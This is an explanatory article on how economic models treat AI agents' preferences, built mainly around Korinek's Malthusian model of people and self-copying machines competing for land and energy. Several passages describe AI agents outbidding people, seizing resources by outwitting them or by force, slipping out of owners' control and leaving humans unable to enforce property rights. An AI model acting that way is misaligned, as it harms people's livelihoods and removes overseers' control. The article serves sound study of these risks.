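# Satiable and unbounded preferences of AI agents in economic models

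## What does it mean for an AI agent to have satiable or unbounded preferences?

Economic models of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes treat an AI system as an agent, meaning a participant in the economy that earns income, owns property, saves and consumes. The modeler must decide what the agent wants and whether it can ever have enough. A preference is satiable if, beyond some finite amount of resources, the agent gains nothing from having more. Utility, the number economists use to express how much an agent prefers an outcome, is unbounded if it rises past any ceiling as resources grow. An intermediate case is easy to overlook, in which utility keeps rising with resources but never passes a finite ceiling.

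The choice between satiable and unbounded preferences matters because people and machines use some of the same inputs, such as land and energy. A satiable agent leaves the rest to others once it has enough, while an agent with unbounded preferences keeps taking more until it can't get any more or the gain isn't worth the resources required.

### Utility as a description of choices

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Classic utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham took the number to measure pleasure. Contemporary decision theorists typically take it to measure only preference, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. An economist can therefore write down a utility function for a machine without assuming that the machine feels anything. Utility measures the agent's preferences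 and is not an additional thing the agent wants. In the Alignment Forum's entry *utility function*, for example, an agent wants chocolate ice cream, and "utility" measures how strongly it pursues ice cream compared with other things.

The gaps between the utility numbers matter as well as their order. Suppose that the chance of rain is 60 percent, and that a walker assigns utility 5 to carrying an umbrella in any weather, 0 to getting wet and 10 to walking dry with free hands. Expected utility, the average weighted by probability, is 5 for taking the umbrella and 4 for leaving it. If the three numbers are changed to 4, 2 and 8, the ranking of outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4. Adding a constant to every number and multiplying every number by the same positive amount are the only changes that never affect which option has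 the higher expected utility.

### An agent or a piece of equipment

Economists have mostly studied AI as a tool that firms use in production, as Hadfield and Koh (2025) observe in *An Economy of AI Agents*. In that approach, people consume, supply labor and have preferences, while machines absorb investment, supply capital services and behave as the technology determines. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, describes both humans and machines as entities that absorb resources to maintain themselves, improve themselves or multiply, and that supply services to production. A modeler can write the behavior of either in the same form as preferences, and nothing in this description requires consciousness. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," Korinek says in the Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, and the economic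 function is the same.

*Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek 2018) presents an earlier version of the framework, in which an entity that absorbs resources x can be described equivalently as maximizing a utility function U(x) or a growth function G(x), the factor by which its numbers multiply from one period to the next. A program that copies itself as fast as its hardware allows fits the utility description even if nothing inside it represents copying as a goal.

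Whether an AI is equipment or an agent affects how to account for a data center's electricity bill. If the AI is equipment, the bill is a cost of making something that a person eventually buys, and an owner who cannot pay it switches the machines off. If the AI is an agent with its own income, it may buy electricity for its own ends, and the purchase may not benefit any person.

Hadfield and Koh caution that training leaves the goals of AI systems opaque, and "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing," even though the textbook agent looks like a natural fit because developers build these systems by optimization. The utility functions below are assumptions that modelers make, not functions observed in actual AI systems.

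### Four shapes of utility

Let x be the amount of resources an agent has. Four formulas cover most of what follows:

- **Satiable:** u = min(x, b), the smaller of x and b. Utility rises one for one up to the satiation point b, then stops.
- **Bounded but always rising:** u = 1 − e^(−αx). Utility approaches 1 and never reaches it; a larger α makes the approach faster.
- **Unbounded but flattening:** u = log x, the natural logarithm. Each doubling of x adds the same 0.69.
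- **Linear:** u = x. The millionth unit is worth as much as the first.

With b set to 10 and α to 0.1, the values are these:

| Resources x | min(x, 10) | 1 − e^(−0.1x) | log x | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.095 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.632 | 2.30 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.865 | 3.00 | 20 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.99995 | 4.61 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | just under 1 | 6.91 | 1,000 |

The table makes sense only down the columns, since the unit of utility is arbitrary.

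People's preference for oxygen is satiable. A diver whose tank fails will fight to reach the surface, but people on land do not stockpile canisters. This example comes from *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas gives an economic example in a parable about an island with fully automated production. Each owner wants ten fish and ten coconuts and no more, so total demand stops at 200 units, although the machines could produce 10,000.

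An agent can have bounded utility without being satiable, as the table shows. When x goes from 100 to 200, the agent with utility 1 − e^(−0.1x) gains about 0.000045, so it takes the extra hundred units if they carry no risk and it gives up nothing for them. The agent with utility min(x, 10) gains nothing and has no reason to take them. When resources are the only thing at stake and nothing is uncertain, the first agent chooses the larger amount every time, just as the logarithmic and linear agents do. Their choices differ only when getting more resources involves risk, delay or the loss of something else they value. A ceiling on utility alone therefore doesn't protect people from an agent that can take everything without such a tradeoff.

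Knowing that an AI's preference is satiable is only limited reassurance, because the satiation point might be a kilowatt or a solar system. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* concerns only preferences that take few resources to satisfy. An agent can also have one satiable preference without being satiable overall. If its utility is min(x, 10) for resources x spent on one project plus log y for resources y spent on another, it eventually stops adding to the first project and puts all further resources into the second.

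### Curvature

The idea that extra wealth is worth less to the rich than to the poor goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. Economists usually express it with a single formula, in which a parameter θ (theta) sets the curvature, or how fast the value of an extra unit falls as the amount grows:

u(x) = (x^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

An extra unit is worth x^(−θ) to an agent that already has x units. At θ = 0, every unit is worth the same, so utility is linear. At θ = 1, utility is log x, and doubling x halves the value of the next unit. At θ = 2, doubling x cuts that value to a quarter.

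| Curvature θ | x = 10 | x = 100 | x = 10,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 99 | 9,999 | none |
| 0.5 | 4.32 | 18 | 198 | none |
| 1 | 2.30 | 4.61 | 9.21 | none |
| 1.5 | 1.37 | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 1 |

When θ is above 1, utility has a ceiling of 1/(θ − 1), because the exponent 1 − θ is negative and x^(1−θ) shrinks toward zero as x grows. When θ is below 1, the same term grows without limit, as does the logarithm at θ = 1. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, run their calculations at θ = 0.7, 1, 1.5 and 2. They prefer values above 1 for a planner acting for humanity, because most estimates of individual people's risk aversion lie there. A modeler who gives an AI agent the same θ is applying estimates about humans to an AI.

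The height of the ceiling means little by itself. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, adds a different constant to the formula and gets a different maximum from the same curvature, but changing the constant doesn't affect whether a ceiling exists. The formula also has no satiation point at any finite θ, because the value of an extra unit, x^(−θ), gets very small but never reaches zero. A modeler who uses the standard function therefore rules out satiable agents by assumption.

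### Wanting more, gambling for more, waiting for more

People often call an agent "greedy" without distinguishing whether it wants more, accepts gambles to get more, or is willing to wait for more. An agent can have any one of these properties without the others.

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which argues for training AI systems to value extra resources less and less, gives the example of an agent choosing between $40 for certain and an even chance of $100 or nothing. An agent whose utility equals the number of dollars it receives gambles, because the gamble has an expected utility of 50 and the certain $40 has a utility of 40. An agent with utility 1 − e^(−0.01x), where x is the number of dollars, takes the $40, because its utility is 0.330 and the gamble's expected utility is 0.316. This second agent turns down the gamble because the last $60 would add less utility than the first $40, and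 it need not fear uncertainty itself. Economists usually use "risk aversion" to mean this effect of the utility function's curvature. Some rival theories, such as rank-dependent utility, add a separate attitude to risk.

Given the same offer, a satiable agent that starts with nothing and has a satiation point of $100 compares $40 with an expected $50 and gambles, as the linear agent does. Satiable agents can take risks while they are below their satiation point. A logarithmic agent, which never stops wanting more, takes the sure $40 if it already has less than $80 and gambles if it has more. An agent with utility 1 − e^(−αx) makes the same choice at every level of wealth, which is one reason *Risk-Averse AIs* favors this utility function for agents that developers hope to keep cooperative with modest payments.

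When the stakes are large, curvature can completely change a decision, even if people always prefer more consumption to less. Jones imagines a society with an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of ending humanity. Both rates are invented for illustration. In the model, the society does best to keep running the AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, up from about six times in the United States today. Under log utility, the value of a year of life rises so slowly that consumption must first grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With θ = 2, consumption needs to rise only 57 percent, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4 percent chance of extinction.

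An agent's willingness to wait depends on its discount rate ρ (rho), the yearly rate at which it values later consumption less than present consumption. Growiec and Prettner try values from 0.2 to 5 percent. At 5 percent, a unit of utility fifty years away counts for about 8 percent of a unit today; at 0.2 percent, it counts for about 90 percent. A satiable agent might wait centuries for its ten units if its discount rate is near zero, while a linear agent with a very high rate might spend everything immediately.

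The curvature of utility, θ, also affects how willing an agent is to wait. In the standard model of saving, an agent that earns a return r and discounts the future at rate ρ chooses consumption that grows at the rate (r − ρ)/θ. With a return of 5 percent and a discount rate of 1 percent, consumption grows by 4 percent a year at θ = 1 and by 2 percent at θ = 2, because a higher θ makes extra consumption worth less to an agent that expects to be rich later. The same θ is also used to describe attitudes to risk. Growiec and Prettner warn that one value may not suit both uses, since how people spread consumption over time need not reveal how much existential risk humanity would accept.

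### What the agents are after

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives some deliberately odd final goals that an AI might have: counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating digits of pi indefinitely, or making as many paperclips as possible. Of these, only the sand count has an end. The thesis of instrumental convergence holds that agents with very different final goals tend to share instrumental ones, which bears on whether an agent with a goal that ends would still gather resources.

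An agent's utility over resources therefore often depends on what the resources can buy. If an agent values paperclips in proportion to their number, and each dollar buys the same number of clips, its utility is linear in dollars. But suppose steel gets harder to find, so that the number of clips grows only with the square root of spending. Given a choice between a sure $40 and a 50% chance of $100, the agent now compares √40, about 6.3, with half of √100, which is 5, and takes the sure $40. Its goal has not changed, and its utility still has no upper bound.

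Modelers have let AI agents want three main kinds of thing: energy and computing power, copies of themselves, and goods of no use to people. Korinek's machines absorb energy and computing power to maintain and improve themselves, and can also spend resources on multiplying. Growiec and Prettner describe an AI with the open-ended goal of maximizing its utility from a good that people have no use for, with paperclips as the cartoon example. Energy for a fixed set of machines has an obvious satiation point, the amount that runs them at full speed, but a wish for copies has none unless the modeler sets a target number.

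### Measuring what is left for people

The human consumption share is the percentage of all consumption, by people and AIs together, that goes to people. If people consume 80 units and AI agents consume 20, the share is 80 percent. If total consumption then grows tenfold, to 1,000 units, and people consume 160 of them, their share falls to 16 percent even though their standard of living has doubled. People can therefore become better off while their share falls, at least for a while. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) warns that this may not last, because AI systems could outbid people for land and energy until necessities become unaffordable, and markets could stop producing resource-intensive goods for customers who make up so little of the economy.

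Korinek notes that what a machine absorbs can count as consumption or as investment, and the human share of consumption depends on which the modeler chooses. If all of it counts as investment, as in models that treat AI as equipment, the human share is 100 percent by definition, however much electricity the machines use.

The human wealth share is the fraction of all wealth that people own, and it can move differently from the human share of consumption. If AI agents save nearly everything they earn, they consume very little, so people might account for 95 percent of this year's consumption while owning only 40 percent of the wealth, a share that shrinks each year. If AI agents instead spent all their earnings on electricity the day they received them, they would account for a large part of consumption but own almost no wealth.

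## What happens when AI agents want energy, compute and copies of themselves?

The economist Anton Korinek has modeled an economy in which people and machines use the same land and energy. Each machine needs only a fixed amount of resources to keep running, but machines that receive more than this multiply. People gain from such machines if people own the land and energy, but they can die out if the machines own them, even though no single machine wants very much and none is hostile.

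The main source for the model is three sets of slides from 2018 and 2019. Korinek does not seem to have published a full paper on it, and his later research summary, *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Korinek 2024), does not mention it. The slides contain the equations and main results but no proofs or numerical examples, so the figures below come from solving the equations for one simple case.

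### Growth in numbers as a goal

In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that population grows until the food supply stops it, which leaves most people near subsistence. Korinek considers this a fair description of the economy before the Industrial Revolution, when land was scarce and technology barely changed. Since then output has grown faster than population, and living standards in rich countries have risen about twentyfold. The model applies Malthus's reasoning to two populations at once, people and machines.

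As before, x is the amount of resources each member of a population absorbs per period, and G(x) is the factor by which the population multiplies. Korinek counts both populations in efficiency units, so a computer that becomes twice as fast counts as two computers. Wishes for energy, computing power and copies therefore all take the same form.

For a population near subsistence, Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, uses this growth factor:

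G(x) = min(1, x/b) × (1 + n)

Here n is the population's maximum growth rate, and b is the lowest income per member at which it grows that fast. With b = 1 and n = 2 percent, the population grows by 2 percent if each member gets at least one unit. It stays constant if each gets about 0.98 units, which is the upkeep of one member, and shrinks by about 8 percent if each gets 0.9 units. Korinek wrote the formula for people in poor countries, but it could also describe a population of machines, with a much larger n.

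The formula has the same shape as the satiable utility function min(x, b), but the population as a whole never has enough, because the population keeps growing as long as there is a unit for each new member. If it grows 2 percent a year, its total needs double every 35 years.

Maximizing U(x) and maximizing G(x) are less straightforwardly equivalent when the agent chooses between gambles. For example, a population might be equally likely to grow by 50 percent or shrink by 40 percent each period. Its average growth factor is 1.05, so an agent that maximizes expected growth over one period accepts the gamble. But one good period and one bad one multiply the population by only 0.9, so if the agent keeps accepting the gamble, the population will almost certainly dwindle.

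### Production with a fixed factor

Korinek works with a single good, which both people and machines absorb. Its output is

Y = T^α (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

L_h and L_m are the numbers of people and machines, and A_h and A_m are the amounts of work that one person and one machine can do. T is a fixed factor, such as land or a limited flow of energy. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, sets how much production depends on T.

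The formula adds human and machine work, so a machine with A_m = 4 can replace four people with A_h = 1. Doubling the land and both populations doubles output, but doubling only the populations raises output by less because each worker then has less land. In a competitive market, the owners of T receive a fraction α of output as rent, and human and machine workers share the other 1 − α according to the work they do.

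In a steady state, when the human and machine populations are constant, output exactly covers their upkeep: s_h L_h + s_m L_m = Y, where s_h is upkeep per person and s_m is upkeep per machine.

Now let α = 1/2, T = 1 and A_h = 1, and let both upkeeps be 1. Output is then the square root of total work, √(L_h + A_m L_m). With no machines, the steady state requires L_h = √L_h, so the human population is 1, which could stand for a billion people. Each person lives on half a unit of output in wages and half a unit in rent.

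### When machines help people

Machines allow more people to live if

(1 − α) A_m / s_m > A_h / s_h

In words, a machine's work per unit of upkeep, multiplied by 1 − α, must exceed a person's work per unit of upkeep. The factor 1 − α is needed because adding a machine doesn't add land. In the example, the first machine in an all-human economy raises output at a rate of A_m/2 per machine and needs 1 unit of upkeep, so it adds more than it uses only if A_m is above 2. A machine with A_m = 1.5 does 50% more work than a person on the same upkeep, but it adds only 0.75 units of output, so less is left for people.

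At A_m = 4, the first machine adds output at a rate of 2. Later machines add less because they share the same land. Adding machines is worthwhile until the last one adds only its upkeep of 1, which happens when output reaches 2. Total upkeep must then equal 2, so L_h + L_m = 2, and total work must equal 4, so L_h + 4L_m = 4. This gives 4/3 people and 2/3 machines, a third more people than there would be without machines.

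In Malthus's world, all of the gain goes into a larger population, and each person still consumes 1 unit. If people instead kept their population at 1 and owned the land and the machines, each would consume 1.25 units. With A_m = 100, each would consume about 25 units.

Only the ratio of a machine's productivity to its upkeep, A_m/s_m, matters to people, so halving the upkeep helps them exactly as much as doubling the productivity. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, point out that this ratio can change quickly for machines but hardly at all for people. People need about as much food as they always have, whereas the computing power that a dollar buys has doubled about every two years. If useful work rose in proportion to computing power, a machine that did half as much work as a person per unit of upkeep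 would reach the threshold of 2 in four years.

### Who owns the land

People would choose 4/3 people and 2/3 machines, but the economy can also settle elsewhere. Korinek's frontier is the set of steady states in which neither population could be larger without the other being smaller. Each point on it corresponds to a division of the land between people and machines:

| Land that people own | People | Machines | Output | Human consumption share |
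|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 | 67% |
| 80% | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 56% | 1 | 2 | 3 | 33% |
| 0% | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0% |

Output doubles from the top row to the bottom row, while the human population falls to zero. When people have 56 percent of the land, the human population is the same size as it was before there were any machines, but the economy produces three times as much.

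At the top of the table, a machine's wage equals its upkeep and people receive everything else. Korinek says this could mean either that people own the machines or that the machines are free but have no property, which he calls "emancipated but broke." Competition from machines has cut the human wage from 0.5 to 0.25, a quarter of what a person needs. The other three quarters come from rent, so even in this best case for people, someone with no land and no share of the rent could not survive.

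At the lower extreme, four machines produce four units and use all of them for upkeep. Korinek uses this case to reject the idea that an economy needs human customers. Machines can buy from one another, and the Darden School of Business reports that Korinek thinks such an economy could function without any people.

In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek lists several ways machines could move the economy down the table. They might own property from the start, or accumulate it because they are more productive or more patient than people, which depends on saving and compound growth. They might also get resources outside the market by outwitting people or by force. Computer viruses already use computing power without buying it. Korinek also cites the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument for instrumental convergence.

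### When human numbers and wages fall to zero

Korinek then lets machine productivity A_m grow without end, and allows for many goods and other forms of production. He concludes that the human wage and the number of people both fall toward zero, a result he names the "Iron Law of Population/Law of Iron Population." He allows three exceptions:

- People stay at the point on the frontier that is best for them, which means that machines have no property rights.
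- Machines have no use for any of the fixed factors that go into goods for people.
- Machines cannot do without some good that only human labor can produce.

In the worked example, property rights protect the size of the human population but not wages. If people own everything and A_m rises from 4 to 100, the human population grows from 1.33 to about 25, but the wage drops from 0.25 to 0.01 and nearly all human income is then rent.

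The exception for separate resources would apply if machines ran on desert sunlight and people needed only farmland. It would stop applying once a solar farm operator could outbid a farmer for a field.

Dependence on human labor protects people only until machines learn the remaining tasks. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) later describes a similar dependence, in which AI systems that need people to restore them after failures cannot drive the human population to zero.

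Korinek compares the human position to that of horses. People and horses lived in symbiosis for centuries, until tractors made horses useless on farms and the horse population of the United States collapsed. The comparison fits people who live on wages better than it fits landowners, because landowners receive rent and horses had no such income.

This difference matters for the result because the exception for property rights looks stricter than it needs to be. If people in the worked example permanently own half of the land, they number about 0.93 at A_m = 4, slightly fewer than if machines did not exist. At A_m = 100 they number about 19, alongside 56 machines. Their share of consumption is only 25 percent, but their population has grown twentyfold because more productive machines pay more rent. In this one-good economy, growth in machine productivity drives people to extinction only if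 their share of the land also shrinks toward zero, because they sell it or have it taken from them.

The results also depend heavily on α. A value of 1/2 keeps the arithmetic simple, but land and natural resources earn much less than half of income in today's rich countries. With α = 0.1 and A_m = 4, the best case for people has about 13,500 people and 88,000 machines, compared with one person in the economy without machines, but the human share of consumption is only 13 percent. When land matters less, the economy can grow far larger before it reaches the limit, but the rent people live on is a smaller part of output.

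If α is zero, the conflict disappears, because output is A_h L_h + A_m L_m and a person's wage stays at A_h however many machines there are. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) likewise concludes that wages could rise or fall once machines can replicate themselves, depending partly on how important natural resources are to production.

### A limit on the number of machines

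Korinek's machines multiply for as long as they can cover their upkeep. Suppose instead that they stop at a total of 1. This reference adds that limit, which is not in Korinek's slides.

If people receive everything except the machine's upkeep, the steady state at A_m = 4 requires L_h + 1 = √(L_h + 4). There are then about 1.30 people, who consume 57 percent of output. That is close to their best case of 1.33, and the limit rules out the outcome with four machines and no people. The machine earns only about 0.87, less than its upkeep, so people cover the difference out of their rent. They would do slightly better with fewer machines.

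If A_m rises to 100, there are about 9.46 people, and they consume 90 percent of output. Without the limit, the best case for people is about 25 people and 25 machines, with people consuming just over half of output. The limit therefore raises the human share, but if people were certain to own everything, it would reduce their potential population by more than half. It is worth having only to protect people against machines that take the land for themselves.

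The machine now earns about 4.78 units and needs only 1. (Its earnings exceed its upkeep once A_m passes about 5.24.) People get this surplus of 3.78 only if they own the machine or can tax it:

| One machine with A_m = 100 | People | Human consumption share |
|---|---|---|
| People own the land and the machine | 9.46 | 90% |
| People own the land; the machine keeps its wage | 5.40 | 53% |
| The machine keeps its wage and owns the land | 0 | 0% |

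In the last row, the human wage is about 0.05, a twentieth of what a person needs. The machine ends up with ten units of output but can use only one. It might give away the other nine, since it gains nothing from them, but no one in the model has a claim to them.

Making machines satiable is therefore not enough to protect people. Each machine in Korinek's model wants only one unit, but if their number is unlimited, 100 of them can use up all the output of an economy with A_m = 100. A developer who wanted to limit what AI agents take would have to cap the energy and land used by all agents together, because a cap on each agent's needs would do little if agents could copy themselves. Markets or natural selection might also favor the agents that copied themselves fastest.

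### How a Malthusian decline might unfold

Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that the competition might at first look like prosperity to the people living through it. AI systems would raise productivity, and the scarce resources they need would mostly be ones that people hardly use, such as silicon. Programmers and owners of intellectual property would do especially well, but workers without useful skills would already see their incomes fall.

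As machines multiply, they bid up the price of land and energy, which people need too, and ordinary people's incomes no longer keep pace with the price of what they have to buy. Korinek and Stiglitz expect that, because of the price of housing and education, more and more people would decide they could not afford enough children to replace themselves, so the population could shrink without anyone starving.

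Workers' losses come from inputs in fixed supply, such as land. Korinek and Stiglitz find that if machines, buildings and everything else in production can multiply along with machine labor, output grows exponentially and human wages need not fall, although labor's share of income goes to zero. If land is scarce, real wages fall and landowners take the gains. Even workers whose wages buy as many manufactured goods as before can lose if housing gets more expensive.

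The supply of a "fixed" factor may eventually grow. Korinek and Stiglitz note that people use only a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and that advanced AI might find ways to collect more energy, including from space. In the worked example, doubling T doubles every population in the frontier table but does not change anyone's share, so people who own none of the land gain nothing.

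If people can buy greater intelligence, Korinek and Stiglitz expect the richest to enhance themselves repeatedly, partly to keep up with one another, until they are effectively a separate species. Everyone else would then compete with them for land and energy, much as with autonomous machines.

### Signs in today's economy

Korinek suspects that the competition has already begun, and regards high-tech corporations as early examples of artificially intelligent agents. They absorb resources to maintain and improve themselves, and their shareholders have limited control over them. He points to rising programmer wages and land prices in Silicon Valley, and to labor's falling share of income. These trends fit the model but could have other explanations, which he does not test against each other in the slides.

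Korinek also tries to measure how much machines absorb. He counts consumer spending as human absorption and investment as machine absorption. In the United States in the second quarter of 2018, consumer spending was $13.9 trillion and investment was $3.6 trillion, both at annual rates, so the human share was 79 percent, leaving government aside. Korinek thinks this understates machine absorption, because most spending on machines is recorded as a business expense.

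But investment also includes houses and factories, which are not agents. Spending on computing for AI was far smaller. According to the Darden School of Business, technology companies spent $20 billion on server farms in 2018, about 0.1% of the economy. The national accounts illustrate how the model's categories could apply to real data, but they are not evidence that machines were competing with people in 2018.

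### Remedies

Korinek and Stiglitz ask whether people should stop AI before it reaches this point, and doubt that people could. One of their worries is that a graduate student in a garage might build the first superhuman AI unnoticed. This seems less likely now than in 2017, because by 2024, according to Korinek, training a leading AI system cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Stopping AI might still be hard for other reasons, such as competition between companies and countries.

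Korinek proposes three long-run policies: a subsistence income for everyone, a "human reservation" and efforts to steer technological progress.

Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that the law could enforce this reservation by forbidding people to sell their land and other scarce resources to AI agents. Otherwise many people would sell, because machines may be more patient than people and may earn more from the same land, so they could outbid any human buyer. Energy is gone once someone uses it, so people would need permanent rights to a certain flow of it.

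The effect of such a rule depends on whether people can lease out their land. If people in the worked example own half of the land and farm it by themselves, their population is 0.5 however productive the machines become. If they rent it to the highest bidder instead, their population is 0.93 at A_m = 4 and about 19 at A_m = 100. A ban on sales that still allows leases is therefore much better for people than a ban on both, as long as the machines keep paying the rent.

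A subsistence income would give people money in place of land. Korinek and Stiglitz say this income would have to rise with the price of land and energy, since a fixed sum would buy less each year as machines multiplied.

Governments could tax rent and give the money to people. *A Synopsis of My Work on AI and the Future of Humanity* (Korinek 2018) finds that all the surplus from worker-replacing machines goes to fixed factors, such as land. Governments can tax these factors without discouraging production, because the tax does not reduce their supply. If the government in the worked example took all of the rent and gave it to people, the economy would return to 4/3 people and 2/3 machines, even if machines owned all the land.

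In practice it can be hard to tell which factors are fixed. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, give the example of rare earth deposits. The known supply is fixed at any moment, but investment in exploration can add to it, and a heavy tax would discourage that investment.

Steering technology means favoring inventions that make people more productive over inventions that replace them. In the worked example, a new tool that doubled A_h to 2 would let the land support 2 people without any machines, compared with 4/3 when machines have A_m = 4 and people lack the tool. The gain might not last, because a machine with a higher A_m would again be worth adding, and people would again need to own the land to benefit.

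Korinek and Lockwood also consider a tax on the AI agent's capital. Their model has no fixed factor, and a single AI entity owns all the capital and spends part of the output on its own goals. It has logarithmic utility, so it never has enough. People live entirely on the tax, and the government has to decide how much capital to take each year and how much to leave to grow. If people also have logarithmic utility, the best tax rate equals the rate at which they discount the future, about 4 percent a year, whatever the AI entity wants.

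The AI entity's patience still affects how much people consume relative to it. If it discounts the future at the same 4 percent, it spends 4 percent of gross output on its own goals, and people get about 49 percent of all consumption. With curvature θ = 2 for people, which makes them less willing to wait, and a gross return of 20 percent after the AI's own spending, Korinek and Lockwood calculate that the best tax rate is about 11 percent. At that rate, people's share rises to about 72 percent, but growth slows.

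Taxes, leases and bans on land sales work only if machines obey human law. Korinek and Stiglitz think people could keep control of machines only somewhat more intelligent than themselves, for instance by threatening to switch off their computers. They write that if the gap became very large, people would be no better able to enforce their property rights against machines than a two-year-old is against adults.

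## Can demand for resources grow without limit when no agent wants that?

Korinek's machines increase demand for land and energy because they multiply whenever they can afford to. Demand can also keep growing when no human or machine has an open-ended goal. Firms may reinvest whatever they earn, and those that reinvest the most come to make up most of the economy. Or a few machines may copy themselves slightly too often without buyers noticing. Whether people lose in either case depends on who owns the firms, who controls the copying and whether some input runs short.

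### An economy that makes its own inputs

In *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, John von Neumann (1945) asked how fast an economy could expand if its goods were made from one another. His model has no utility function.

Suppose there are two goods, machines and energy. One unit of energy makes two machines, and one machine yields 0.845 units of energy before it wears out. Both processes take one period. An economy with 200 machines and 130 units of energy will have 260 machines and 169 units of energy a period later. Both amounts have grown by a factor of 1.3, and they will grow by the same factor every period if firms put everything back into production. The two goods grow by the same factor only if they start in this proportion. With 200 of each, the economy would have 400 machines next period but still only 169 units of energy.

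In the general model, process i uses up a_ij units of good j and produces b_ij units of it, and x_i is the scale at which firms run the process. The economy can expand by a factor α each period if, for every good j,

α Σ_i a_ij x_i ≤ Σ_i b_ij x_i

In words, this period's output of each good must cover the inputs needed next period. Prices y_j and an interest factor β must also satisfy, for every process i,

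β Σ_j a_ij y_j ≥ Σ_j b_ij y_j

so that no process earns more than the rate of interest. A good in surplus has a price of zero, and firms do not run a process that earns less than interest. Von Neumann proved that a solution always exists and that α equals β. Their common value is also the fastest expansion that the technology allows. In the example, a unit of energy costs about 1.54 machines, and firms earn 30 percent whichever good they make.

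The proof needs constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs doubles output. It also needs natural resources and labor that can expand without limit, and assumes that people reinvest all income above the necessities of life. Kurz and Salvadori (2004) point out in *Von Neumann, the Classical Economists and Arrow–Debreu* that the model leaves out consumer preferences entirely.

Workers appear in the model only through the necessities they consume, which count as inputs just as fuel does. If producing 1.3 units of output takes 1 unit of input without workers' food and 1.1 units with it, including the food lowers the growth factor from 1.3 to about 1.18. The economy still can't grow faster by starving workers, because production would stop. Once machines do all the work, food for people no longer contributes to production, and anything people receive slows growth.

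In such an economy, growth would be fastest if nothing went to people. Firms would own machines that need energy, computing power, maintenance and upgrades. They would buy these inputs because they couldn't expand without them, so demand would keep growing even if no machine wanted anything.

*We Won't be Missed* studies an economy where computing power can do all valuable work. It finds that output eventually becomes linear in computing power and labor, so doubling both doubles output. Growth then comes from computing power, and labor's share of income goes to zero.

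In Imas's parable, demand stops at 200 fish and coconuts because the owners want no more, and everything on the island goes to their meals. In von Neumann's economy, firms buy from one another, and demand has no such ceiling. But an owner who has had enough fish has no obvious reason to keep building machines that catch more, and von Neumann assumes this reinvestment without explaining it.

### Firms that pay people and firms that do not

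Competition could make demand for resources grow without limit even when no agent wants that. Suppose two firms of equal size have machines that turn 1 unit of inputs into 1.3. One firm reinvests everything, so it grows by a factor of 1.3. The other pays 10 percent of its output to people and reinvests the rest, so it grows by a factor of 1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17.

| Periods | Firm that pays nothing | Firm that pays 10% | Second firm relative to first | People's share of all output |
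|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 5% |
| 10 | 13.8 | 4.8 | 35% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 190 | 23.1 | 12% | 1.1% |

Over the 20 periods, the amount people receive grows 23-fold, so they become much richer even though their share collapses. In this example, the firm that pays nothing doesn't harm them because it doesn't use anything they need.

For a firm with a 30 percent return, a payment of 10 percent of output is 43 percent of profit. HET Website's *Von Neumann System with Consumption* describes economist Michio Morishima's version of the model, in which owners consume a fraction c of their profits. Growth is then g = (1 − c)r, where r is the rate of profit. If owners consume 10 percent of a 30 percent profit, their firm still grows by 27 percent per period, and after 20 periods it is 63 percent the size of a rival whose owners consume nothing. Owners who want to consume therefore slow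 growth, but they stop it only if they consume all the profit.

Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, argues that competition would push these payments to zero. Firms grow mainly out of the earnings they keep, which for the whole economy are

RE = F − wL − (i + δ)K − g

Here F is output, wL is wages, iK is the dividends and interest that go to households, δK is the wear on capital and g (not the growth rate above) is net taxes. Every payment to a person reduces RE. If firms run by highly capable AI compete with few legal limits, firms with no human owners, such as nonprofits or companies that other companies own, outcompete those that pay households. Eventually, almost all remaining demand is firms' demand for investment goods, which Pueyo says "would serve no purpose." This goal emerges from the competition, so the programmers need not have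 chosen it.

Pueyo compares shareholders in such an economy to parasites, which live off organisms that process information better than they do. Parasites persist by breeding very fast, but Pueyo can't think of anything similar that shareholders could do.

This thought experiment deliberately leaves out political and technical obstacles, but it also leaves out an important source of growth, which is money from investors who expect a return. A firm that will never pay anyone has to grow from its own earnings alone, so the firm that pays 10 percent might overtake it by selling shares. This advantage would shrink as people came to own a smaller part of the money available to invest.

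The outcome also depends on who owns the firm that pays nothing. If people own it, their share of consumption is low but their share of wealth is not. Their firm is 190 times as large as what they started with, and they can order it to start paying. People lose only if they can't give that order, because the firm has no human owners or its managers no longer obey them.

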